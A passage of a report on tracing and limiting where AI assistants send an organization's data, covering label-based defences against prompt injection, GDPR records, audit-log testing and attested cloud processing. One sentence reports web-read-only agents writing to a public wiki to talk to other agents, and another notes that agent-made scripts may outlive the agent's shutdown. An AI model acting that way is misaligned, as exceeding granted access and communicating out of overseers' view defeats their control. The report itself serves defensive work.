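### Labels that decide what an agent may send

These records all describe what an agent has done. Information-flow control, a decades-old technique, instead attaches labels to data and checks them before the agent acts. Much of the research on applying it to AI agents comes from Microsoft.

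One kind of label lists who may read an item. If an agent combines two items *x* and *y*, only people who may read both may read the result *z*:

R(*z*) = R(*x*) ∩ R(*y*)

Suppose only the clerk and the head of purchasing may read a note on the supplier's finances, and only the clerk and the supplier may read the email thread. Only the clerk may then read a letter that draws on both. When the agent tries to send the letter to the supplier, the software blocks it because the supplier is not in R(*z*).

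Another kind of label records whether an item is trusted. A supplier's email is untrusted because an outsider wrote it and could have hidden instructions to the model in it, an attack called prompt injection. Text that draws on any untrusted item is also labeled untrusted, and the software blocks important actions unless the decision to take them was based entirely on trusted data.

Labels spread quickly in this scheme, because one outside email makes the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, therefore hides untrusted text from the main model. It gives the model a name such as "email 1", which the model can pass to other tools without reading the text. A separate model without tools reads the email and can return something as small as a yes or no. Debenedetti and colleagues published a related design, CaMeL, in 2025. Its plan can't depend on anything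 the tools return, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). That should make the agent's steps easier to list in advance, but it limits the tasks the agent can do.

#### What the checks cost

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. 152 prompt injection attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without protection, and none succeeded with the label checks on. However, the checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 75% to 37% on office tasks and from 93% to 20% on Slack tasks. FIDES, with the same checks, completed 59% of office tasks and 48% of Slack tasks. On travel tasks it did worse than the ordinary agent with checks (41% against 73%), mainly because GPT-4o mishandled the hidden items. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

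Kolluri and colleagues estimate that such defences stop agents from completing up to 30% of tasks. They consider the usual comparison unfair because benchmarks don't count how often an unprotected agent in real use asks a person to approve its important actions. Their own agent, Prudentia, has access to the labels and can ask the user to vouch for an untrusted item. If an email contains ten tasks, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions, though one careless approval can then let all ten through. Prudentia reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES.

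Kim and colleagues extended the approach to the shell with Flowsh, which runs each command in a closed environment and records every file the command opens and every server it contacts. Flowsh holds back changes to files until it has checked the labels, and it checks each network request before sending it. The researchers tested Flowsh with a current model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 office-style tasks and 19 attacks, three times each. They compared it with sandboxes, which allow or block files and websites according to a fixed list.

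| Protection | Tasks completed with approvals | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed without approvals | Attacks that succeeded without approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox, which allows everything | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

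Flowsh took 17% to 34% more time than the lax sandbox and used 17% to 55% more tokens, the units of text that models process and vendors usually charge for. Most of its difficulties came in tasks that combine untrusted and confidential data, where it completed 21 of 27 runs with approvals and 6 without. The clerk's task is one of these, because it combines a supplier's emails with internal files.

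The test also used an ideal approver, who refused every step an attacker had influenced and allowed the rest. According to Anthropic figures that Kim and colleagues cite, people approve about 93% of permission requests from Anthropic's coding agent and pay less attention as requests accumulate. Fewer requests should help, but nobody has yet tested whether people judge Flowsh's requests better.

#### What the labels leave open

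Someone has to create the labels. Costa and colleagues assume that labels already exist or that software can infer them, for example by treating an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. If the hypothetical municipality inferred them from folder permissions, the HR officer's spreadsheet would be labeled as readable by every manager, repeating the original mistake. Flowsh gives unlabeled files a default label, and each label covers an entire file.

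The rule that the researchers tested also deliberately lets an agent that has read only trusted data send confidential data to anyone, because no outsider can have influenced the agent. The results therefore show protection against attackers but provide little evidence about agents that overshare by mistake. Kim and colleagues note that removing this exception would catch such mistakes, but would probably lead to more approvals and fewer completed tasks.

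The labels also do not show which data reached the AI service. These designs treat the model as trusted, so they do not stop confidential text from reaching the company that runs it. An investigator can learn from a label such as "clerk only" how sensitive a file is, but not which documents went into it.

Flowsh handles missing records sensibly. Its monitor pauses a command when the list of opened files is about to overflow. If the monitor still misses a file, Flowsh assumes the command could have read anything and applies the strictest label. For the clerk's agent, Flowsh would assume the missing twelfth item was the most sensitive of the 240,000.

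### Overseeing an agent with an incomplete record

Some duties don't require a complete log of what an agent reads. To approve an agent before anyone uses it, a manager needs to know its purpose, permissions and possible recipients, which describe where data could go. Approving a single action is harder because a clerk can check a letter's text and address but may not recognise that a sentence came from a confidential note, and the software can't identify the source unless it links reads to messages.

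Shutting off an agent also requires little record of what it has done. On 20 August 2025, Salesloft and Salesforce could cut off Drift's access to Salesforce by revoking its tokens, without knowing what the intruders had read, but they needed a list of the tokens. An organization can't do the same for an agent that nobody has listed, and revoking a token doesn't bring back data that has already left. Scripts and MCP servers created by an agent may also keep running after the agent is switched off.

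An incomplete log of an AI agent's activity can still trigger an alarm when the agent writes to an unfamiliar address or opens 4,000 files in an hour. But it can't support a monthly claim that no confidential data left the organization.

Investigations are hampered most, because the organization has to treat everything the agent could reach as possibly exposed, much as Google advised Drift's customers to treat their tokens. With 240,000 items, the office might have to warn far more people than the incident affected or decide, without good grounds, to warn nobody.

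### Tight permissions or complete records

One could object that the office should spend its money on permissions instead of records. A complete log of the clerk's agent would only document its access to 240,000 items, while limiting the agent to a purchasing folder with 300 items would remove most of the risk. The Drift thefts support this view. With better logs, customers would have learned sooner what they had lost, but narrower tokens would have reduced what the thieves could take.

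The objection holds for agents with one narrow job. An agent that only checks delivery dates doesn't need access to anyone's mailbox, and limiting its access is easier than recording everything it might do.

It is weaker for general assistants. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the strict sandbox blocked every attack but completed fewer than half of the tasks. The standard sandbox completed about three-quarters, and failed mainly because its list excluded websites that the tasks needed. Fixed permissions also can't express some important rules. For example, the clerk's agent may read the note on the supplier's finances and may write to the supplier, but it shouldn't include the note's contents in its messages.

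Permissions may also allow more than their names suggest. Kim and colleagues mention OpenAI agents that were allowed only to read the web but wrote to a public wiki and used it to communicate with other agents. An office that had listed those agents as "read-only" would have had no reason to look for outside recipients.

The office also needs some record to tighten permissions. If the log shows that the agent opened files in only four folders over three months, an administrator can remove its access to the others with little risk of breaking anything. So tightening permissions should come first, and a partial log is enough for that. A fuller record becomes necessary when an agent has to keep broad access. The most valuable entries are then those for messages and requests that leave the organization, because they are far fewer than the reads and the office can't take them back.

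## Judging how complete the record is

An office that has an inventory still has to decide how far to trust it. Legal compliance is a poor guide.

### What the law requires

Article 30 of the GDPR requires a controller to keep a record of how it handles personal data. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal site, the record must include the purposes, the categories of people and data, the "categories of recipients", any country outside Europe that receives the data and, where possible, when the organization will delete the data.

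An office could record the clerk's summary as "supplier correspondence; names and contact details; IT service providers; United States". That would probably satisfy Article 30. But "IT service providers" covers both Microsoft and Anthropic, and the entry would look the same if nobody had used Copilot all year. CNIL, the French data protection authority, expects more. According to its *Record of processing activities*, the record must reflect what actually happens to the data and allow the organization to identify precisely who receives it.

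Citizens can also ask for more than the record has to contain. In a January 2023 case against Austria's postal service, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a controller must name the actual recipients of a person's data if that person asks, unless it cannot identify them or the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. An office with a compliant record may therefore be unable to tell a citizen which companies received her medical letter.

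Article 28 requires the contract with a vendor acting as processor to state the types of personal data and the purpose of the processing. The vendor may act only on the controller's documented instructions, and must allow audits and give the controller the information needed to demonstrate compliance. These information and audit rights are the customer's strongest legal means of checking a vendor's statements, although a small municipality has little prospect of inspecting Microsoft's data centres. If a subprocessor breaks its obligations, the processor remains fully liable to the controller.

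Article 35 requires a DPIA to describe the planned processing systematically, so the DPIA covers possible data flows. The controller must review it when the risk changes, for instance after a vendor changes a default setting.

The GDPR is less strict about incomplete records after a data breach. Article 33 normally gives the controller 72 hours to notify the regulator. The controller has to give the approximate number of people affected only where possible, and can supply details later. An office that doesn't know exactly what an agent read can therefore still meet the deadline.

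The GDPR's record-keeping duty may soon apply to fewer companies. It already exempts organizations with fewer than 250 staff in some cases. Le Monde Informatique's *RGPD* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Parliament voted to free companies with fewer than 1,000 staff from keeping the full record unless their processing is high-risk. Separately, the EU's governments agreed in October on a negotiating position for wider changes to the data protection rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Companies that no longer need the record will still need contracts with their processors and answers for people who ask about their data.

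The EU's AI Act adds duties for organizations that use high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. These duties do not apply yet. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package of amendments that the European Commission intended to cut companies' compliance costs. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the part on AI postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

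Summarising a supplier's emails is not a high-risk use. An office that did use Copilot for a high-risk purpose would have to check its log settings, because Purview keeps logs for 180 days by default, one to four days short of the required six months.

### The European Commission's contract with Microsoft

The European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent authority, oversees how EU institutions handle personal data under a regulation similar to the GDPR. In May 2021 it began investigating the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365, because the Commission seemed not to have resolved several concerns from an earlier inquiry.

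On 8 March 2024, the EDPS found that the Commission had not sufficiently specified which types of personal data Microsoft collected for which purposes (EDPS, 2024). The contract also did not make clear which data could go to which recipients outside Europe, and the Commission had never worked this out for itself.

The Commission had a contract with definitions, a DPIA, a published register entry and privacy statements for staff. The supervisor examined what information these records gave about "service generated data", which Microsoft's servers create while running an online service. The contract's description was circular because it listed the data by Microsoft's own categories and defined those categories by the service that generated the data. The register entry gave four examples, including the user's network address and email address. An annex listed the events that cause Microsoft to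 create such data, but not what the data contained.

The Commission could not easily have filled this gap. Its DPIA noted that Microsoft publishes no inventory of service-generated data because it considers the design proprietary and disclosure a security risk. Microsoft gave the supervisor some excerpts, which the supervisor considered a selected snapshot. The supervisor demanded a list of the types of personal data, but not of every dataset. An investigator would want more detail, though such a list would still be more than the Commission had.

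The Commission received a reprimand and had until 9 December 2024 to comply with two main orders. It had to map its transfers, including the data, recipients, countries, purposes and any onward transfers. It also had to stop data from going to Microsoft and its subprocessors in countries without an adequacy decision, which is the EU's finding that a country's law protects personal data well enough. The Commission and Microsoft both went to court to annul the decision against the Commission, according to heise online's *Microsoft 365*.

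The supervisor closed the case in July 2025. In *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365*, Wiewiórowski (2025), who headed the authority, told the Commission that it was "now in control of what happens". The Commission had specified the types of data and the purposes, and the amended contract listed the countries that could receive data. The Commission had also taken steps to keep the specification accurate if Microsoft changed its services. Microsoft had finished its EU Data Boundary, and the documents showed that transfers to countries without an adequacy decision had been rare since December 2024.

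The case produced a much better description, but it took four years and an institution with its own legal service. The conclusion rests on documents. Wiewiórowski's letter mentions a compliance report, clarifications and contract amendments, but no inspection of Microsoft's systems. EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025) adds that closing the case does not confirm compliance with provisions outside the investigation. The case also closed before Anthropic became a subprocessor and flex routing was introduced, so its closure is weak evidence about Copilot today.

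The supervisor's notice on its own use of Microsoft 365 contains a more useful entry. EDPS (2026) reports that DG ITEC, the European Parliament's IT department, has blocked the sharing of Office's diagnostic data with outside parties, including Microsoft, and collects some of it itself. A technician with an intercepting proxy could check this in a day. The notice dates from April 2026, two months after the Parliament switched off the AI features on its members' devices.

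### Registers that pass their checks

Since January 2025 the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial companies in the EU to keep a register of all their contracts for IT services and submit it to their regulator. Supervisors used the 2025 registers to designate 19 technology providers as critical, according to the *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026) from the EU's three financial supervisory authorities.

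Many faults in that round were clerical. Simmons & Simmons' *Irish firms to submit Register of Information by March 2026 deadline* lists errors in file structure, missing identifiers and broken cross-references. The European Banking Authority therefore added a second round of checks in April 2026, after companies had passed the technical ones. Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information* gives examples of entries these checks look for, such as a supplier named "not applicable" and a parent company with the identifier "9999999DUMMY99999999". Both entries fill a required field, so a check for empty fields would accept them. Malta's financial regulator warned companies that it might send back registers its portal had marked "Accepted" (MFSA's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 on Digital Operational Resilience for the Financial Sector* (2026)).

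The new checks still cover only what companies entered, so a supplier that a bank left out has no name or identifier to check. *DORA additional data quality feedback* (2026), from Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, describes 23 of the checks, which apply to names, identifiers, parent companies, the country of the supplier's head office and the company's total assets.

Such omissions matter less to the supervisors than to the bank. Supervisors will still notice a provider that hundreds of companies use, even if some forget to list it. But a bank that wants to know whether its own data reached that provider has only its own register to search.

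### Estimating what two searches missed

The hypothetical municipality can estimate how many AI tools are missing from its list by searching twice, with methods that work independently of each other. Suppose its proxy log reveals 60 tools, and an anonymous staff survey reveals 40, of which 24 are also in the log. The survey therefore found 24 of the log's 60 tools, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the tools in use, the total is about 100:

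N ≈ (60 × 40) / 24 = 100

The combined list has 60 + 40 − 24 = 76 tools, so it covers about 76% of the total, and about 24 tools are on neither list. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They tag and release the fish they catch, then check what share of a later catch has tags.

A reviewer can use the method to judge a colleague's inventory without checking every entry. If the reviewer's own search finds 40 tools and 24 of them are on the inventory, then the inventory covers about 60% of the tools in use.

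The estimate is rough because it rests on only 24 matches. The 95% confidence interval for the total is about 81 to 118 tools, so the combined list could cover anywhere from 64% to 94% of them.

The larger problem is that some tools are easier to find than others by any method. Suppose the municipality really has 150 tools, of which 50 are popular and 100 obscure. The proxy log shows 40 popular tools and 20 obscure ones, and the survey finds 30 popular and 10 obscure, so the totals are 60 and 40, as before. If the two searches are independent within each group, they share 24 popular tools and 2 obscure ones, or 26 in all. The combined list of 74 tools covers 49% of the true total, but the formula estimates a total of 92, which would put coverage at 80%. The municipality could not detect this mistake from its own numbers.

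The estimate leaves out tools that neither search can find, such as an app that staff use only on their own phones and won't admit to in a survey. It is therefore usually best read as a minimum.

Some errors make the estimate too high instead. If staff call a tool by a different name from the one in the proxy log and the municipality misses four matches as a result, the overlap falls to 20 and the estimate rises to 120. The estimate is also too high if most survey answers come from people who work at home without the proxy.

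The municipality also has to compare the two lists before it uses either one to improve the other. Searching the proxy log for every tool that staff mention is a good way to find more tools, but it creates matches that an independent search would not have produced. A third search helps test whether the searches are independent. If the estimates from different pairs of searches are far apart, at least some of the searches are not independent. Even if the estimates agree, all three searches may have missed the same tools.

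### Testing a log with planted files

A technician can test how complete an audit log is by creating a known number of file reads. She plants a different phrase in each of 60 files, as in the interception test, and asks Copilot one question about each file. The log should list every file whose phrase appears in an answer.

Suppose all 60 are there. If the log missed 5% of reads at random, the chance of finding all 60 would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no more than about 5%, but she can't say that it is zero. In general, if all *n* planted reads appear, the highest miss rate still plausible is

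p = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The table applies this to the clerk's agent, which read 12 items for the late delivery.

| Planted reads, all logged | Highest plausible miss rate | Chance that the log lists all 12 reads, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3% |
| 60 | 5% | 55% |
| 300 | 1% | 89% |

If one of the 60 reads is missing, the upper limit rises to nearly 8%. The technician would also have a specific failure to investigate, which may be more useful than the percentage.

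The calculation assumes that the test reads resemble the real ones and that faults occur at random, but software faults often affect only one kind of request. Early in 2026, Copilot ignored data loss prevention rules for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. A technician who had planted 60 labelled emails in the inbox would probably have seen the rule work every time. The 2025 audit-log fault likewise appeared in only some of Copilot's answers.

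Spreading the tests over many kinds of request is therefore better than repeating one. The technician could vary the application, folder and file type, ask for answers with and without sources, and include an agent as well as the chat window. With 12 kinds and five tests of each, five clean results for one kind still allow a miss rate of up to 45% for that kind. But if a fault affects every request of one kind, the first test of that kind will reveal it, while 60 tests of another kind would miss it.

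The technician should also date any clean result, because faults can return after a fix, as they did in Copilot Studio's log. At least a few tests should be repeated after major updates.

### Reviewing a colleague's inventory

A reviewer who has to decide whether to rely on someone else's inventory can start with these questions:

- Where did the list of features and tools come from, and did anyone look for unapproved tools?
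- Does it name the recipients? If an entry gives only a category, the reviewer should ask how the office would answer a citizen who wants to know who received her data.
- What is the evidence for each entry, and on what date did somebody obtain it?
- Does the entry describe data that could go to the recipient or data that did?
- What could the author not find out? An inventory without a single "unknown" is suspicious, since even the European Commission could not obtain a full description of Microsoft's service generated data.
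- Has anyone run a second search or a planted-file test, and which kinds of request did the test include?
- Who reads the vendors' notices, and how soon does a change reach the inventory?

The reviewer should then recheck a random sample of entries against the consoles and contracts. The author shouldn't choose them, because people tend to offer their best work. The formula for planted files applies here too. If ten entries from a long inventory are checked and all are correct, up to about 25% of the rest could still be wrong. If thirty are checked and all are correct, that falls to about 10%.

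Some signs that an inventory is out of date are visible without opening a console. If every entry has the same date, somebody probably filled in the inventory all at once and nobody has updated it since. Invoices may list software missing from the inventory, or the inventory may still include products the organization stopped using long ago. An entry is also doubtful if the vendor has published a new list of subprocessors since the last check.

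Copilot has changed recently, so its entries are fairly easy to date. An entry that lists Claude under Anthropic's own terms describes the position before 7 January 2026. One that gives Europe as the only place of processing and doesn't mention flex routing may date from before April. If an EU office lists Claude as off, somebody should check the entry again on 9 December.

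## Restricting or verifying flows that cannot be traced

A reviewed inventory will still list some data flows as unknown. The organization can stop such a flow or limit the data that enters it. If it needs the feature unchanged, it can look for better assurance about the recipient.

### Switching features off and blocking addresses

The simplest option is to switch a feature off, as the European Parliament did on its members' devices. An administrator can usually do this in a minute and reverse it later, without first working out where the data goes. But switching a feature off often stops more than the unknown flow. For example, the only controls that stop Copilot's Required Service Data also turn off Copilot.

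If a feature has no off switch, the IT department can block its network addresses with a firewall. This works even if the vendor's software ignores its own settings, but only if the feature has its own addresses. Copilot often shares addresses with the rest of Microsoft 365, so blocking them would probably also stop email. Apple's AI features are easier to separate, because Siri's dictation servers, Siri's search service and the link to ChatGPT each use a different address. But an office firewall doesn't cover a phone on a mobile network.

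### What Siri sent despite a setting

In *AppleStorm*, Magid (2025) tested what Siri, Apple's voice assistant, sent from a Mac. He works for Lumia Security, which sells software for monitoring AI use. Greeting Siri or asking it the time caused no network traffic. When he asked about the weather, Siri contacted its search service and its dictation servers.

Magid could read the message sent to the search service. It listed the weather apps on the Mac, including one inside a virtual Windows computer, and gave coordinates that matched the café where he was working. It also contained the title of a confidential document from the note-taking app Notion.

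Certificate pinning protected the traffic to the dictation servers, so Magid altered the running Siri program to make it skip the certificate check. When he had Siri send a WhatsApp message, Siri also sent Apple the text and the recipient's phone number. Ordinary interception would have missed this, the most sensitive finding, and few IT departments would go as far as Magid did. The dictation servers are outside Private Cloud Compute, the specially protected system Apple built for demanding AI requests.

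Magid then turned off the setting that lets Siri "learn" from WhatsApp, and Siri still sent Apple the text. The setting may have worked as Apple intended, since its name refers only to learning, but an office that had listed it as a safeguard would have been wrong. Siri could still send the WhatsApp message after Magid blocked Siri's connection to Apple's servers, so the task didn't require sending Apple a copy of the text.

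In his conference slides, Magid classes messaging and email requests as "on-device" but lists data that Siri sent to Apple for both. Data may therefore leave a device even when an inventory lists it as "processed on the device".

#### Apple's reply

Lumia reported the findings in February 2025. Apple acknowledged the issue in March and said it would work on a fix. In July it told Lumia that the issue came from other companies' use of SiriKit, the interface that connects apps to Siri, and wasn't a privacy issue in Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. Magid then found the same behaviour in Apple's own iMessage and in a test app he built from Apple's documentation, so WhatsApp probably hadn't misused SiriKit. The result still fits Apple's position that SiriKit works this way by design.

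Apple told the press that it "respectfully disagrees" with the research and pointed to its Siri privacy policies, according to CyberScoop's *Research reveals possible privacy gaps in Apple Intelligence’s data handling* (2025). One sentence in that article states that the messages pass through Private Cloud Compute, which contradicts Magid's account. Anyone who copied it into an inventory would have listed the better-protected recipient by mistake. Apple also says it doesn't store the transcript unless the user has opted in to "Improve Siri and Dictation", according to EFF, a digital rights group. Magid's test can't confirm or refute that because it shows only what left the Mac.

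Apple has since rebuilt Siri, so an office should repeat the test before relying on it. The old results may stay relevant longer in the EU. IBTimes UK's *Apple Stores iCloud Data on China's Government Servers* quotes an Apple executive as saying that the new Siri won't come to iPhones or iPads there with this year's software releases.

### Checking that a switch works

A technician can check whether a switch turns off an AI feature by recording the test laptop's traffic and logs with the feature on, then off, then on again. She repeats the same actions each time on text that contains a planted phrase. If the feature's traffic doesn't return in the third round, something other than the switch may have made it disappear in the second, such as a change to an address that her filter doesn't recognise.

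She needs to repeat the test enough times, because some features send data to the cloud only part of the time. Suppose a writing assistant does so in 30% of uses and handles the rest on the device. Even if the switch does nothing, there is a 17% chance of seeing no cloud traffic in five attempts (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). With ten attempts the chance falls to about 3%.

She should compare the traffic with the vendor's log. If a log entry has no matching traffic, the request probably came by another route, such as the same account on a phone. She should also try the browser and consumer versions, because a block can miss one of them, as happened with the consumer version of Copilot.

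Disconnecting the laptop is a quick extra test, but the result is easy to misread. A feature that works offline can run on the device, but it may still send data when connected, as Siri did with the WhatsApp message.

Like a planted-file test, this test goes out of date after major updates. Apple began using Google's servers for some AI features in 2026. Christoffel (2026) reports in *Apple adds new popup for AI features* that the change came with iOS 27 but had already reached some apps on iOS 26, so an office that delayed upgrading could still have been affected. Apple asks the phone's user for permission before sending the data, but the user may not know the employer's rules.

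### Limiting the data or moving the model

Removing a feature's access to sensitive files works even if nobody knows where the feature sends its data. An administrator can move medical letters to a system that has no connector to the AI assistant, then test the restriction by asking the assistant about a planted letter. Clerks then lose the assistant's help with those letters. The restriction also doesn't cover text that an employee types, pastes or dictates, so it wouldn't have stopped the WhatsApp message from reaching Apple.

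An organization can also run a model on its own devices or servers, the only one of these remedies that can replace an unknown recipient with a fully known one. On its own server, it can record each prompt exactly as the model received it, including the text that grounding added, which no customer can do inside Microsoft's cloud. But it has to buy the hardware, maintain the software and protect the new log, and the models it can afford to run are usually weaker than the vendors' best ones.

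A claim that an AI assistant runs on an organization's own servers also needs checking. If the assistant can search the web, its queries leave those servers, and a platform that an organization calls its own may run partly elsewhere, as the European Parliament's does.

### Contract terms and outside audits

InfoQ (2026) quotes a Reddit user who sorts cloud AI services into three kinds. Some providers can see and keep everything. Others promise "zero data retention", meaning they keep no logs. A few offer "zero operator access", meaning hardware prevents the provider's staff from ever seeing the data.

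A provider with zero data retention can still see data while processing it, and customers must trust its promise to keep nothing. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* argues that researchers generally cannot verify that promise, and that a software update might accidentally start logging sensitive data. Apple was presenting its own alternative, but the missing entries in Copilot's logs also show that a cloud provider's software can behave differently from its documentation for months.

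Contracts still have advantages. Nearly every business product comes with one, and a contract can forbid uses that no technical check reveals, such as training a model on stored data. It also gives the customer a legal claim if the vendor breaks its promise.

An audit adds the judgement of someone who has seen the vendor's systems. Google hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review Private AI Compute, its protected cloud system for AI features on phones and other devices. The public summary, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), reports that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, including 15 on the summary. They examined the architecture, parts of the source code and the rules on outgoing data, but not the platform of AMD processors that isolates some of the system's servers or the phone apps that use the system.

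The reviewers found several faults, including one that might let an attacker identify a user by comparing the timing of messages through the relay that hides users' addresses. They rated this as hard to exploit, and Google replied that the large number of users makes the matching difficult. Anyone who cites an audit in an inventory should record its date, its scope and who paid for it, because "independently audited" alone would wrongly suggest that the reviewers had also examined the phone apps.

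### How Private Cloud Compute proves what it runs

Private Cloud Compute lets a device check the server before it sends anything. The check relies on a fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. According to Apple's 2024 description of the design, a request goes through these steps:

1. Apple enters the fingerprints of each software release in a public log. Nobody can remove an entry without others noticing.
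2. Apple publishes the software itself so that researchers can examine it. This can happen up to 90 days after the log entry.
3. Each server runs only code that Apple has signed. A security chip holds the server's decryption key, which nobody can copy out.
4. The user's device asks for available servers. Apple's system suggests a few without knowing who is asking.
5. Each suggested server supplies an attestation of its software. The device compares this with the public log and encrypts the request only for servers that match.
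6. A relay that another company operates hides the device's network address.
7. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

If Apple installed server software that secretly copied prompts and left that version out of the log, devices would not send it data. If Apple listed the version, researchers could find the copying code, though perhaps only after 90 days. Apple also writes the device software that checks servers against the log, so researchers have to examine both the server and device software.

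#### A flaw in listed software

Apple offers rewards of $50,000 to $1 million for flaws in the system, according to SecurityWeek. In 2026 a researcher named Drinor received $150,000 for a flaw in the program that prepares a server when it starts. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the program unpacked downloaded archives without checking the file names inside them, so a manipulated archive could write files almost anywhere on the server. Drinor used this to redirect telemetry, including telemetry about the model's work, to an outside server.

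An attacker would have needed a privileged position in the network to exploit the flaw, according to its official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026). The record lists every release before the repaired one as affected. Devices would have accepted those releases because attestation shows which software a server runs, not whether it has flaws.

The case also supports publishing the software. Drinor found the flaw with research tools that Apple provides, and the published source code contained an empty validation function. Microsoft's customers had no comparable way to look for the fault that left file reads out of Copilot's log.

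#### The move to Google's data centres

In June, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres. The Next Web (2026) reports that Siri now handles simple requests on the device and sends harder ones to Apple's servers. The most demanding go to Google Cloud, where a model built with Google's Gemini technology runs on Nvidia chips.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises the same protections there. Apple keeps a public ledger of the hardware, and for the most sensitive components the attestation relies on at least two independent chip vendors, so one compromised vendor shouldn't be enough to forge it. However, Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer and to publish an updated security guide and details of its research programme later in the year.

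In June, Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* observed that outsiders must largely take Apple's word for the arrangement's security until they can inspect it. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write that the platform meets Apple's goals, but they work for Google, which helped to build it. An inventory entry for Apple's AI features should therefore list Google Cloud as a possible processing location and record whether the promised guide has appeared.

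### Google's Private AI Compute

Private AI Compute has the same purpose, but when NCC Group reviewed it in 2025, the user's device didn't check the server's software itself. The device held a fixed public key, and Google's internal key store held the matching private key. The key store decrypted data only for a server with a valid token from Borg Prime, the system that manages jobs across Google's network. Borg Prime issued the token after checking the server's attestation, so the device had to rely on Google's internal check.

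| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute, 2024 design | Google's Private AI Compute, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the server's software | The user's device | Google's internal systems |
| What the company publishes | Fingerprints and the software itself | Fingerprints |
| How outsiders can test the system | Research tools and rewards for flaws | Audits, with wider access planned |

Anderson and colleagues concluded that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, and that data would be exposed only if Google "as a whole organization" decided to expose it. They consider some trust in the vendor unavoidable. A chip has to read the text to run a model on it, so its designer could always add a hidden way to send that text elsewhere. Computing on encrypted data would remove this risk, but the known methods are far too slow for AI. The same reasoning applies to Apple's chips.

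In *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google announced that experts would later be able to inspect the attestation evidence. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that Google has since published a tamper-proof record of the server software and the results of an independent audit, and that devices will be able to verify the software before sending data.

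Google also plans to let the system store earlier requests in the cloud, encrypted with keys held only on users' devices. Until now it has erased everything when a task ended. Once an office's devices use this memory, the inventory entry for what the recipient keeps will change from "nothing" to "an encrypted history".

### What attestation leaves open

Attestation shows which software may handle the data, but not which data an organization's staff sent. Private Cloud Compute deletes each request, has no general-purpose log and accepts requests without identifying who made them. These features protect the user, but they also leave Apple with no record that could show an office whether a citizen's medical letter went through the system. Any such record has to come from the device. Google says Pixel phones list requests to Private AI Compute in their network logs, which would at least show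 when an employee used it.

The proof also covers only requests sent to the attested servers. In Magid's tests, a plain question about the weather went to Siri's ordinary servers, while the same question addressed to ChatGPT went through the Apple Intelligence system, with a copy to Siri's servers. The two routes had different privacy policies, and the user couldn't tell which one Siri would take. An office that lists Apple under "attested processing" would be describing only some of what its Macs send.

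Attestation also does not limit what an assistant does with its access. If Siri can read a mailbox and send messages, it could forward a confidential email while running exactly the software in the public log.

Organizations can also buy protected processing for their own AI projects. Williams (2026), in *Google launches two new TPUs for long-context AI and hardware-level data security*, describes a new cloud chip system for banks, insurers and health services that protects data while a model processes it. Google says this protection causes almost no loss of speed. Before relying on such a service, a customer should ask whether its own software can check the attestation or whether the provider does the checking.

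### Comparing the costs

| Measure | What the office then knows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the feature off | Nothing goes through it, if a test confirms this | Lost function, and some staff may turn to unapproved tools |
| Block its addresses | Nothing reaches those servers from the office network | Other functions may fail, and addresses change |
| Remove access to sensitive files | Which files the feature cannot fetch | No AI help with those files |
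| Run the model locally | What the model received, if the office logs it | Hardware, upkeep and usually a weaker model |
| Rely on a contract and audit | What the vendor promised and what an auditor saw | Little work, but weak evidence about any particular request |
| Require attestation | Which software may handle the data | Few services to choose from, and no list of the data sent |

The effect on staff is the hardest drawback of a ban to estimate, because there are no good measurements of how employees behave afterwards. Suppose 200 employees each summarise ten email threads a week with an approved feature, which sends 2,000 threads a week to its vendor. If the office switches the feature off and one employee in ten starts pasting two threads a week into a free chatbot, the number of threads leaving the office falls by 98%, to 40 a week. But those 40 go to companies the office has no contract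 with, and no log lists them.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the vendor. If the vendor had a data processing agreement and a usable audit log, the office has replaced 2,000 partly documented flows with 40 that it can't document at all. If the vendor wouldn't disclose where it processes data, switching the feature off is clearly better.

For the municipality's 11 applications with undisclosed locations, the kind of data matters more than the number of users. An AI feature in the sports hall booking software could stay on under an ordinary contract, with its location marked as unknown. A feature that reads social services files should stay off until the vendor names the recipients or the municipality can run the model itself. Attestation alone wouldn't be enough for these files, because the municipality must also be able to tell a citizen whether the feature received her file.
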